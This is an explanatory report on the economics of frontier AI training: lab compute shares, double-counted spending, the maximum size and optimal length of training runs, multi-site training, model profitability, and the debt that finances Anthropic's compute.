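DeepMind's compute = non-cloud half − search, advertising and other internal uses + Gemini for cloud customers

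DeepMind's share of Google's compute exceeds half only if Gemini for cloud customers uses more than Google's other internal systems do. Epoch AI guesses that it uses less, which would put DeepMind slightly below half. For example, if internal systems used 800,000 of Google's 4 million H100-equivalents and Gemini for cloud customers used 600,000, DeepMind would have had half the total (2 million) minus 800,000 plus 600,000, or 1.8 million, which is 45% of the total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million. Google as a whole had more than twice as much compute as OpenAI, but it is not clear that DeepMind had more.

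DeepMind's 1.8 million H100-equivalents in this example would still include chips used for inference. If research took half, as at OpenAI in 2025, about 900,000 would have been available for experiments and training, less than a quarter of Google's total. Applying the same fraction to Alphabet's $91.4 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 gives about $21 billion for model research. That is probably too high, since some of the money went on ordinary servers and offices, and some on capacity for later years. The estimate is very rough, but much better than using the full $91.4 billion.

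Meta's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, shares the company's chips mainly with its recommendation system. Meta owned around 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting chips of its own design. If the chips were still split roughly evenly, as estimated for mid-2025, the lab would have had no more than about 1.2 million. Epoch AI thinks the lab's share may since have risen considerably, because Meta began prioritizing advanced models in late 2025. Meta also signed large contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Its accounts record that compute as rent or leases, so the $72 billion of capital expenditure increasingly understates the compute Meta can use.

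Meta has good reason not to move too many chips away from its recommendation systems. It credited AI recommendations with much of a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook and of a 30% increase in time spent on Instagram videos. Epoch AI suggests that scaling up these systems over several years could add tens of billions of dollars to annual revenue. A new language model would have to be very valuable to be a better use of the same chips, at least in the short term.

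Both breakdowns are guesses based on a handful of company statements and outside estimates, and the categories overlap. A better language model can improve a recommendation system, and the same engineers may work on both. Epoch AI has no equivalent estimate for Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop their own large models. It considers their efforts less mature than Google's or Meta's and says it knows little about their scale.

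### How the same dollar appears several times

Labs and cloud companies are customers, suppliers and shareholders of one another, so a single purchase of chips can show up in many headline figures. Imagine that a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab. The lab agrees to spend the $5 billion on renting chips from the cloud company over five years, and the cloud company buys $5 billion of chips to fulfil the contract. Leaving out power, buildings and profit, the two companies would report the following:

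| Company | Item | Total | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Money raised from investors | $5 billion | At the start |
| Lab | Purchase commitment | $5 billion | At the start, then shrinking |
| Cloud company | Contract backlog | $5 billion | At the start, then shrinking |
| Cloud company | Capital expenditure | $5 billion | When it buys the chips |
| Lab | Compute expense | $5 billion | $1 billion a year for five years |
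| Cloud company | Revenue | $5 billion | $1 billion a year for five years |

These entries add up to $30 billion, or $35 billion with the chipmaker's sales, but there are only $5 billion of chips. The chips are real and in use, and each entry is correct in its own accounts, but the total counts the same chips more than once.

Google and Anthropic have a similar relationship on a much larger scale. Alphabet owns shares in Anthropic, and if Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog of future customer payments includes all of Anthropic's $121.3 billion cloud contract, the contract makes up about a fifth of it. Rijo found that another $16.8 billion of the backlog comes from Crux AI, a venture that Google partly owns.

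Alphabet owns shares in SpaceX as well as Anthropic. When Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing capacity, Alphabet's own accounts include neither the rent nor the chips.

These shareholdings also distort profits. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet recorded net gains of $99.0 billion on shares it owned, more than twice its operating income of $40.8 billion. Alphabet attributed the gains mainly to SpaceX and a private company that it did not name. The Chinese news report *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (凤凰网, 2026) names Anthropic along with SpaceX as a source. Most of the second-quarter gain was unrealised, meaning Alphabet had not sold the shares, so it could not have spent the money on chips. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on the same portfolio. Microsoft avoids this distortion by also publishing its profit without the effect of its OpenAI investments, which added $207 million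 in the September 2026 quarter and subtracted $3.09 billion a year earlier.

Adding the labs' compute expense to the capital expenditure of the companies that own the chips counts the labs' chips twice, so an analyst has to choose one measure. The labs' compute expense measures what the labs use in a year, and the owners' capital expenditure measures what the industry is building. Adding Anthropic's compute expense to Amazon's technology and infrastructure costs also double counts, because both include the cost of the servers that Anthropic rents from Amazon.

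### A $1 billion and a $10 billion run beside these budgets

Research expense is a reasonable yardstick for the size of a training run relative to the rest of a company's product development. The run should then be measured by its amortised cost, because research expense includes depreciation on owned chips rather than their purchase price. For Alphabet, the $16.8 billion of mostly shared AI research is a better yardstick for how much of the company's AI effort one model would absorb. None of these percentages shows whether a company could afford the run, because so little of the research budget can be reallocated.

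Capital expenditure is the better measure of whether a company could build the cluster, but it has to be compared with the price of the cluster. A four-month run uses up one-fifteenth of the value of equipment that lasts five years. If the whole $1 billion cost of a run were depreciation, the equipment would have cost $15 billion. That is 16% of Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025 and more than all of Apple's. For a $10 billion run, the equipment would have cost $150 billion, more than any of the five companies spent in the years shown here. The much smaller percentages in the last two columns below give only a sense of scale. They apply to a company that already has the equipment and has other uses for it after the run.

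The most direct way to compare a technology company with a lab is by chips instead of dollars, which avoids differences in accounting. By that measure, Google's model developers and OpenAI were probably close at the end of 2025, although Alphabet's capital expenditure that year was nearly six times what OpenAI spent on compute.

The percentages would be lower with newer figures. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $159.8 billion over the four quarters to September 2026, so a $10 billion run would have been 6% of it instead of 11%.

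| Company and year | $1 billion run, share of research expense | $10 billion run, share of research expense | $1 billion run, share of capital expenditure | $10 billion run, share of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | 1.6% | 16% | 1.1% | 11% |
| Amazon, 2025 | 0.9% of the broader category | 9% of the broader category | 0.8% | 8% |
| Apple, year to September 2025 | 2.9% | 29% | 8% | 79% |
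| Meta, 2025 | 1.7% | 17% | 1.4% | 14% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | 2.8% | 28% | 0.9% | 9% |

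## How large a single run present budgets would allow

A lab with the compute budget OpenAI planned for 2026 would spend about $3 billion on its largest training run if it divided its compute in the usual way. It could spend about $10 billion if it used all its research chips on the run for four months. The largest data centre of November 2026 could supply only about $3 billion to $5 billion of compute in four months, so a $10 billion run would have to last longer or use several sites.

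### From a yearly budget to one run

The usual allocation is the product of three numbers:

largest run = yearly compute budget × research share × largest run's share of research compute

OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If 60% of that goes to research and the largest run takes 10% of the research compute, the run costs $3 billion. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, as before, the money would buy about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, almost four times the estimate for Grok 4.

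The $50 billion figure comes from testimony, and OpenAI may spend less. Anthropic will probably spend about $29 billion on compute in 2026, which would allow a $1.7 billion run with the same shares. The 60% share for research lies between OpenAI's shares for 2024 and 2025. The weakest assumption is that the largest run takes 10% of research spending, because OpenAI's largest run probably took less than that in 2024 and perhaps only 4% in 2025. If research took half the budget, as in 2025, and the run took 4% of that half, $50 billion would allow a run of only $1 billion.

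If the largest run takes 25% of research compute instead of 10%, it costs $7.5 billion. No well-supported estimate for a leading lab is that high, although Claude Mythos Preview might have reached it. A four-month run that uses 25% of a year's research compute occupies three-quarters of the research chips while it lasts. GPT-4.5's run occupied perhaps 40% of OpenAI's research chips.

In August 2026, Jeetu Patel, president of Cisco, gave a similar figure of $3 billion to $5 billion for training a frontier model, according to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. This is only a rough check, because Cisco sells network equipment to the companies that build AI data centres and the report does not explain what the figure covers.

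A lab can give a training run more than its usual share of chips by taking them from other work, but it can't spend a year's budget in four months, because the budget mostly pays for chips by the hour and only a third of the year's chip-hours fall within any four months. The table applies this limit to OpenAI's planned $50 billion, with 60% going to research and spending spread evenly over the year.

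| Chips given to the run | Cost of the run | What the lab gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of research chips for four months | $3 billion | Little beyond the usual |
| 75% of research chips for four months | $7.5 billion | Most experiments |
| All research chips for four months | $10 billion | All experiments |
| All chips for four months | $16.7 billion | All experiments and all customers |
| All chips for a year | $50 billion | The same, for a year |

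A lab could also rent extra chips for the run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but it would have to compete with other users for the rest. The price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page summarises a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Extra capacity at short notice is therefore expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter.

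### What four months of a gigawatt costs

The cost of a run can also be worked out from the cost of the data centre. Epoch AI puts the price of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, which is $7.6 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. Running costs add $0.9 billion a year, bringing the total to $8.5 billion a year. A four-month run that fills the site would therefore cost about $2.8 billion.

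Five gigawatts of data center capacity would cost $190 billion to build and $4.5 billion a year to run. The building cost is slightly less than Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026. A four-month training run would cost about $14 billion, including a share of the building cost.

The simple five-year spread gives the same yearly cost as Epoch AI's more careful model, partly because two errors roughly cancel. It overstates the cost by writing off the buildings as fast as the servers, although the buildings last longer, and understates it by leaving out the return that investors expect on $38 billion. The life of the servers matters more. The four-month run would cost $2.3 billion if they last seven years and $4.3 billion if they last three.

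Both methods leave out researchers' pay and any time the site stands idle before or after the run. The model also describes a site that draws all its power from the grid and pays no sales tax on its equipment, because most American states exempt such equipment. A company that has to build its own power plant would probably pay more. Multiplying by five is also a simplification, because costs do not rise exactly in proportion to size and few places can supply five gigawatts.

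The cost of a gigawatt also depends on what the gigawatt covers. The $38 billion figure is for a gigawatt of capacity for the computing equipment alone. Another Epoch AI estimate, on a similar basis, is $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Using the $44 billion figure would raise the cost of the four-month run to $3.2 billion. But a gigawatt for the whole facility, including cooling, costs closer to $30 billion, because less of the power reaches the servers.

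Labs that rent computing capacity pay more than this. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady rate in 2025, it averaged about 1.13 gigawatts. Its $16 billion compute bill then came to about $14.2 billion per gigawatt per year, two-thirds more than the owner's cost. At that rate, four months of a rented gigawatt would cost about $4.7 billion. OpenAI's bill may include storage and other services, which would make this estimate too high. But if its capacity figure includes power for cooling, the price per gigawatt of computing equipment was higher.

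In four months, a gigawatt of recent chips could do more than three times as much computation as $3 billion buys at 2024 rental prices for H100s. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that ten gigawatts of Nvidia's GB200 racks could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, at 30% utilisation. At that rate, one gigawatt could do about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in four months, twelve times the compute used to train Grok 4. The newer chips are more efficient, and the calculation appears to use their speed for eight-bit numbers.

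### The largest single site

The data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle had the most power in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts but the most computing power, because its chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had about 824 megawatts. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

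According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, but that estimate rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Growth has also been uneven. As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027, when several much larger ones should open.

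A training run may not get all of a site's computing power, because operators divide sites among users and run many jobs at once. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division, the software company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. To use the whole site for one run, SpaceX would have to move its customers elsewhere or break its agreements with them.

### How long a run can last

A developer that can't get more chips can train for longer. Training for twelve months at the same site costs three times as much as training for four, and allows three times as many operations. But chips and training methods improve in the meantime, so a rival that starts later can finish at the same time with a better model.

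Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a calculation. A developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and a date by which the model must be ready. Starting early gives the chips more time to work, while starting late gives the developer better chips and better methods. If those improve together at a continuous rate g per year, the useful computation by the deadline is:

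useful computation ∝ run length × e^(−g × run length)

The best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the combined yearly growth rate of the factors that favor waiting to start. Sevilla and colleagues put hardware progress at 0.281 a year, which alone gives a best length of about 3.6 years. Including better algorithms cuts this to 1.2 years. It falls to 6.5 months if the budget also grows and the developer can't add chips once the run has begun, because waiting then brings a larger gain.

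Epoch AI has since updated the inputs, and now estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together these make g about 1.4 and the best run length 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. By the formula, for the same spending on chips, a four-month run achieves 79% of the best result, a one-year run 94%, and a two-year run only 46%. Runs of a year are therefore defensible, but much longer ones waste money.

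Developers may not choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the calculation with past runs and found that their lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the proposed limits. But the data did not support the account of how researchers decide, and two of the assumptions appeared to be false. The argument also applies less well to a lab that rents a small part of a cloud company's chips, because such a lab does better by waiting and then using many more chips briefly. A lab that needs most of a cloud company's capacity for its run can't do that.

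The risk of failure is another reason to keep runs short. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 128 servers, hardware failures interrupted training at least every day or two. Developers save copies of the model so that they can resume after an interruption, but a mistake in the design or data can spoil months of work.

A site's size and a run's length together limit what a developer can spend there. The table uses a cost per gigawatt-year of $8.5 billion for an owner and $14.2 billion for a renter. The second site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, is the largest that Epoch AI expects by 2028.

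| Site | Four months, owner | Four months, renter | 8.6 months, owner | 8.6 months, renter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, November 2026 (1.04 GW) | $2.9 billion | $4.9 billion | $6.3 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 (2.26 GW) | $6.4 billion | $10.7 billion | $13.8 billion | $23.0 billion |

Anthropic rents New Carlisle, so it could in principle spend about $10 billion on a single run there, but only by using the entire site for almost nine months.

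### Training across several sites

Developers can get around the limit of one site by linking several. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on more than one cluster, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Google's clusters were in nearby buildings. In a test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

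In the simplest method, each site has a complete copy of the model and processes a share of each batch of data. Each site calculates an adjustment to the parameters, then the sites exchange and combine their results, and all apply the combined adjustment before starting the next batch. The distance between sites hardly slows training if the exchange takes much less time than the computing.

Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, next to gas power plants with spare capacity. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Very large batches waste computation, so Epoch AI capped each batch at about 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run would need 1.8 million updates to the model in 100 days, or about one every five seconds.

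Fibre-optic cable 4,800 kilometres long would link the sites, and a signal would cross it in 24 milliseconds. Exchanging the results for such a large model would take longer, about 220 milliseconds in total over a connection with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. In the worst case, the run would last five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the server racks.

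The drawbacks of spreading a run over many sites are mostly practical, since a chain of sites has more points of failure and cables across many states need many permits. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to fill the largest single sites they can get, and to use many sites mainly for runs above ten gigawatts. The number of chips that can usefully join a run of fixed length is also limited, wherever they are. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that adding chips forces the system to move more data per second, both inside each chip and between chips.

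Microsoft has built a smaller version of this by connecting its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with a dedicated network so that they can train one model together, according to its article *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, says there that training now needs "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". Microsoft has an interest in this claim because it sells the capacity, but it has also paid for the cables linking the sites. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the two sites together would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that summer, slightly more than the 1.1 million it expected at Colossus 2.

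Sites without such cables have to exchange results less often, which may make the model worse. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers that exchanged results only once every 1,000 steps. Communication added just 6% to the work, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a version trained in one place. One small test is weak evidence about a frontier run on dedicated cables, but it does suggest that a lab can't simply combine whatever chips it rents around the world and expect the same result as training in one place.

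### Putting the whole budget into one run

In the extreme case, a lab spends its entire yearly compute budget on one run. For OpenAI in 2026, this would be a year-long run costing $50 billion. At $14.2 billion per gigawatt-year, it would use about 3.5 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity of New Carlisle. But OpenAI rents compute from several companies, whose sites hold different generations of chips and mostly lack the cables needed to train one model together. Much of the budget would probably pay for chips that the run couldn't use efficiently.

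The lab would also lose its customers. As a rough guide, four months of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending cost about $13.1 billion. If a third of that served customers, closing the service would free about $4.4 billion of compute for the run. Anthropic would lose up to $13.6 billion of revenue over the same months, even if Amazon, Google and Microsoft continued to sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces on their own chips. Each extra dollar for the run would cost up to about three dollars in sales, and some customers would not return.

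Stopping all experiments for a year costs less at first but harms the model more. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a rival that continued its research could match the $50 billion run with about $17 billion, or between $8 billion and $25 billion across the 90% range for algorithmic progress. The lab could narrow this gap by adopting published methods, but it would have no compute to test them on its own data. Even one trial at 1% of the full size would cost $500 million, about as much as training Grok 4.

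A failed run of this size could put OpenAI out of business. If a $3 billion run produces a useless model, OpenAI loses 6% of its yearly compute and can try again within months. If a $50 billion run fails, OpenAI loses more than a year of revenue at the August 2026 rate and has neither a new model nor the research for the next one. Sevilla and colleagues make a similar point about long runs, which is that an investor who is unsure of the future avoids tying up money in one long project.

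A more realistic maximum is a run that uses most of a lab's research chips for several months and none of the chips that serve its customers. For OpenAI in 2026, such a run would cost $7.5 billion to $10 billion over four months. A run that used all of the research chips for 8.6 months would cost about $21 billion, but it would leave none for experiments during that time.

### Runs from $1 billion to $1 trillion

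The table shows the capacity a four-month run would fill at each price. The last column shows the cost of building data centres of the size given in the owner's column.

| Cost of the run | Capacity at the owner's cost | Capacity at the renter's price | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.35 GW | 0.2 GW | $13 billion |
| $10 billion | 3.5 GW | 2.1 GW | $134 billion |
| $100 billion | 35 GW | 21 GW | $1.3 trillion |
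| $1,000 billion | 353 GW | 211 GW | $13.4 trillion |

OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and the largest technology companies could pay for a $1 billion run out of their ordinary budgets, and several existing data centers are large enough for it. MiniMax and Z.ai would need new funding to pay for it.

A $10 billion run would use a third of OpenAI's research compute for 2026 and about half of Anthropic's. Either company could afford this once if it accepted a long pause in other research. Google could do it with less disruption. Renting all the compute that Google DeepMind may have had at the end of 2025 would cost about $10.5 billion for four months at $2 per H100-hour, and Alphabet has since doubled its capital expenditure. The other large cloud companies have enough money, but they would have to take many of the chips from paying customers. Any company would need several linked sites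 or eight to nine months to complete a run this large.

No lab could pay for a $100 billion run from a year's budget, since it is twice OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 and more than three times Anthropic's. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash and available credit in September 2026, so it could in principle afford to rent the chips, but it could not get enough of them. The run would need 21 gigawatts, and outside forecasts put Anthropic and OpenAI at five or six gigawatts each at the end of 2026. Building the data centres would cost more than three years of the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, at the rates in their latest full accounts. Even if the run were stretched to 8.6 months, it would need about 16 gigawatts at the owner's cost, which is the top of the range that Epoch AI has projected for the largest runs of 2030.

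People who speak of a $100 billion or $1 trillion project often mean the price of the cluster, which is much easier to reach than the same spending on a single run. A $100 billion cluster would have a capacity of about 2.6 gigawatts, and a four-month run on it would cost its owner about $7.5 billion. A $1 trillion cluster would have ten times the capacity, and a four-month run on it would cost about $75 billion.

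No company could afford a training run that itself cost $1 trillion. That is about the world's annual spending on AI data centres and chips at the 2026 rate, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output and 3% of America's. The United States government could conceivably raise that much, but the data centres would cost about 13 times as much as the run and need 353 gigawatts. All the AI chips in the world drew only tens of gigawatts in mid-2026.

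## Whether a larger run would pay for itself, and who would finance it

In its four months as OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5 did not earn back the cost of the research that preceded it, though it probably earned back the cost of its final training run several times over. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic could pay off a $10 billion run in two to five months if it put all its gross profit towards the cost. Lenders will finance the chips for such a run because they can repossess them if the lab stops paying. If the run fails, the lab and its shareholders bear most of the loss.

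### Profitable models at a loss-making company

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both argued that a model can make money even though the company behind it loses money every year. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model, which then earns $2 billion after running costs. If the lab spends $5 billion on the next model while the first is earning that money, it loses $3 billion. The second model earns $10 billion, but the lab is then spending $25 billion on a third, so it loses $15 billion. Each finished model has returned twice its development cost. The losses grow because the lab spends five times as much on each new model, and it would make a profit if it held spending at $5 billion.

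Epoch AI tested this argument on OpenAI in a January 2026 study with the newsletter Exponential View, and revised the study in March. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so the study covers everything the company sold from the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. All the figures are estimates based on press reports and company statements.

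| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue, August to December 2025 | $6 billion |
| Inference for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development, April to August 2025 | $5 billion |

OpenAI's gross margin was about 30%, with a 90% range of 25% to 45%, compared with 60% to 80% at a typical software company. OpenAI roughly broke even after the costs of staff, marketing and administration, but before research and the roughly 20% of revenue that it reportedly pays Microsoft. Free users account for much of the low margin, because they used 40% to 50% of the inference compute. The margin would have been 60% to 67% if only the cost of serving paying customers were counted.

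Epoch AI derived the $5 billion for research from an estimated $15 billion that OpenAI spent on research in all of 2025, including $8.3 billion for compute, $4.6 billion for staff and about $1 billion for data. It counted only the four months between the release of OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, in April and the release of GPT-5. Even in that period, OpenAI spent more than twice as much on research as it made in gross profit in the four months after GPT-5's release.

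Whether this refutes Altman and Amodei depends on what counts as the cost of a model. If GPT-5's final run cost no more than the $370 million estimated for GPT-4.5, the $2 billion of gross profit was more than five times that cost. The model fails to pay for itself only when experiments, data and researchers are included. OpenAI has to cover those costs too, so including them is better for judging whether its business works, but less useful for judging whether a particular run was worth its cost.

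Epoch AI admits that there is no precise way to assign research costs to a single model. Earlier reasoning models such as o1 probably helped with GPT-5, and OpenAI was probably developing GPT-5.1 during the months for which Epoch AI counts only revenue. Including the cost of that work would make GPT-5 look less profitable. But much of what OpenAI learned from GPT-5 will help it build later models, so part of GPT-5's research cost should be assigned to them.

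By that argument, GPT-5 could still pay for itself, but only if most of the research carries over to later models. Its $2 billion of gross profit covers 40% of the $5 billion spent on research, so later models would have to cover the other 60%. GPT-5 would also have to cover part of the research from before April 2025, though this would be a smaller sum because OpenAI's research spending was growing about 2.3-fold a year. Counting carry-over therefore makes a lab's models look more profitable while its research spending is growing fast, but the benefit disappears once that spending levels off.

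A longer commercial life would also help a model pay for itself. When Epoch AI counted GPT-5.2 as part of the GPT-5 family, it added about $2 billion of gross profit in three months, but also at least $2 billion of research spending. That brought the family's gross profit to about $4 billion, against more than $7 billion of research spending. Another three months of sales might have let it break even, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Epoch AI therefore compares models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure".

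Epoch AI, which does paid work with both OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. A model that loses money can still attract customers and investors for its successor. Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, after paying for all its current research as well as for serving customers. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan notes that it remained profitable on an adjusted basis, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, though that margin fell from 19% to 15%. The figures are unaudited and cover only two quarters, but they show that a leading lab's sales can roughly cover the cost of both the models it is selling and the ones it is building.

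### What a $10 billion run has to earn

A run pays for itself when the gross profit from the model covers the cost of the run:

revenue needed = cost of the run ÷ gross margin

At GPT-5's margin of 30%, a $10 billion run needs $33 billion of revenue to pay for itself. The model has to earn this before a better one replaces it, so the table also gives the annual revenue needed for three model lifetimes.

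| Gross margin | Revenue needed | Annual rate, 4-month life | Annual rate, 8-month life | Annual rate, 12-month life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $33 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | $33 billion |
| 40% | $25 billion | $75 billion | $38 billion | $25 billion |
| 60% | $17 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion | $17 billion |
| 80% | $12.5 billion | $38 billion | $19 billion | $12.5 billion |

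OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year in August 2026. At a 30% gross margin, that is about $1 billion of gross profit a month, enough to repay a training run costing about $10 billion in ten months. At a 60% margin, repayment would take five months. Both periods are longer than the four months GPT-5 lasted.

Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, but its margin is uncertain. In December 2025 the company projected a margin of about 40%. Downing's estimate that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill implies more than 80% for the first half of 2026, and Palazzolo's figure, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, is higher still. These higher figures may be overstated, because Anthropic's compute bill leaves out the chips used for its sales through cloud marketplaces. Anthropic would earn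 back the cost of a $10 billion run in about four and a half months at a 40% margin, and in a little over two months at 80%.

These times assume that all gross profit goes towards the run, but it also has to pay for staff, marketing and other research. OpenAI's research compute for 2026 would cost about $30 billion if it spends as planned on compute and 60% of that goes to research. Covering the $30 billion would take $100 billion of revenue in a year at a 30% gross margin, or $50 billion at a 60% margin, which is still more than OpenAI was earning in August. Successful runs also have to cover the cost of failed ones, so if one run in four produces nothing worth selling, the other three each have to earn a third more.

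A lab choosing the size of its next run needs to compare the extra revenue from a larger run with the extra cost, because a cheaper model would have earned some of the total revenue anyway. A $10 billion run costs $9 billion more than a $1 billion run, so at a 60% margin it has to bring in $15 billion of extra revenue to cover the difference. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, this means 22% more revenue over the model's lifetime if it lasts a year and 66% more if it lasts four months. The lab controls neither the lifetime nor the margin, and both affect the required increase equally.

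Nobody outside the labs knows how much extra revenue a larger run brings. If the run trains a model with more parameters, each answer also costs more to produce, which reduces the lab's margin unless customers pay more. Price competition is already affecting Anthropic, where contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. GPT-5's small final run suggests that OpenAI doesn't always see the largest possible run as the best investment.

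Competition can also make a run worth buying when it brings in no new revenue. If a lab would lose $15 billion of sales to a rival by not spending the extra $9 billion, then spending it is sensible even if the lab's sales only stay level. The rival faces the same choice, so both labs can be right to spend the money and still end up with the same customers as before and $18 billion less between them.

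### Misjudging growth by a year

A lab has to order most of its compute a year or two before it knows what its models will earn. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports how Amodei described the danger in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was then running at around $10 billion a year. Two more years of such growth would take it to $1 trillion, so in theory the company could order $1 trillion a year of compute in advance. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

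Because growth is so fast, an error in forecasting it could leave revenue far below the bill. At fivefold growth, revenue after two years would be $250 billion, a quarter of the $1 trillion bill. If tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. Amodei therefore preferred to buy less and risk turning customers away, and he accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending recklessly.

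Since then, Anthropic has erred by buying too little compute in advance. Its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, 11 times the 2025 figure, even if fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's. If the $5.0 billion of compute it had to buy at short notice in the third quarter had cost 11% less, Anthropic would have broken even instead of making an operating loss. Its caution therefore cost it money, but the damage was small compared with bankruptcy.

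The danger of ordering too much compute remains, because Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold in a year, slightly below the fivefold growth at which Amodei's hypothetical company fails. Anthropic isn't in that position, because it did not order compute for tenfold growth, as that company did. Its commitments for the 12 months to September 2027 are about $70 billion, roughly its current annual rate of revenue.

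If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, and its staff and other costs stayed at the third-quarter rate of roughly $22 billion a year, it would fall about $24 billion short in the first year. Its $146.6 billion of cash and available credit would easily cover that. From October 2027 its commitments average about $116 billion a year, so the shortfall would grow to about $70 billion a year and the money would run out in 2029. Anthropic could probably last longer, because this estimate ignores the proceeds of its planned share sale, any contracts it could cancel, and the fact that it pays some staff costs in shares. It would have several years to react to a misjudgment, instead of going bankrupt within one.

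Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to keep paying for capacity. If compute continued to cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, commitments of $116 billion a year would require $200 billion of annual revenue, three times the third-quarter rate. Williams also thinks revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may be close to saturation. Contracts that either side can cancel, like the one with SpaceX, reduce this risk, but they also let the supplier withdraw capacity. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimates that an emergency move out of SpaceX's data centres would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

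### Borrowing against chips and buildings

In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. It could not have paid for this out of sales, but other companies borrowed to finance it. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of this debt, much of it raised in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply.

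The largest part is $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Funds managed by Apollo, an investment firm, led the lending, along with Blackstone, another investment firm, and several global banks. They lend to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the loans with interest. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

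A separate company holds the racks, the lease and the debt, which keeps the deal apart from Anthropic's other business and lets lenders see which payments and equipment back their loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so little of the debt is ever owed on equipment that hasn't been delivered. They expect to have lent around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

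The debt has three classes:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

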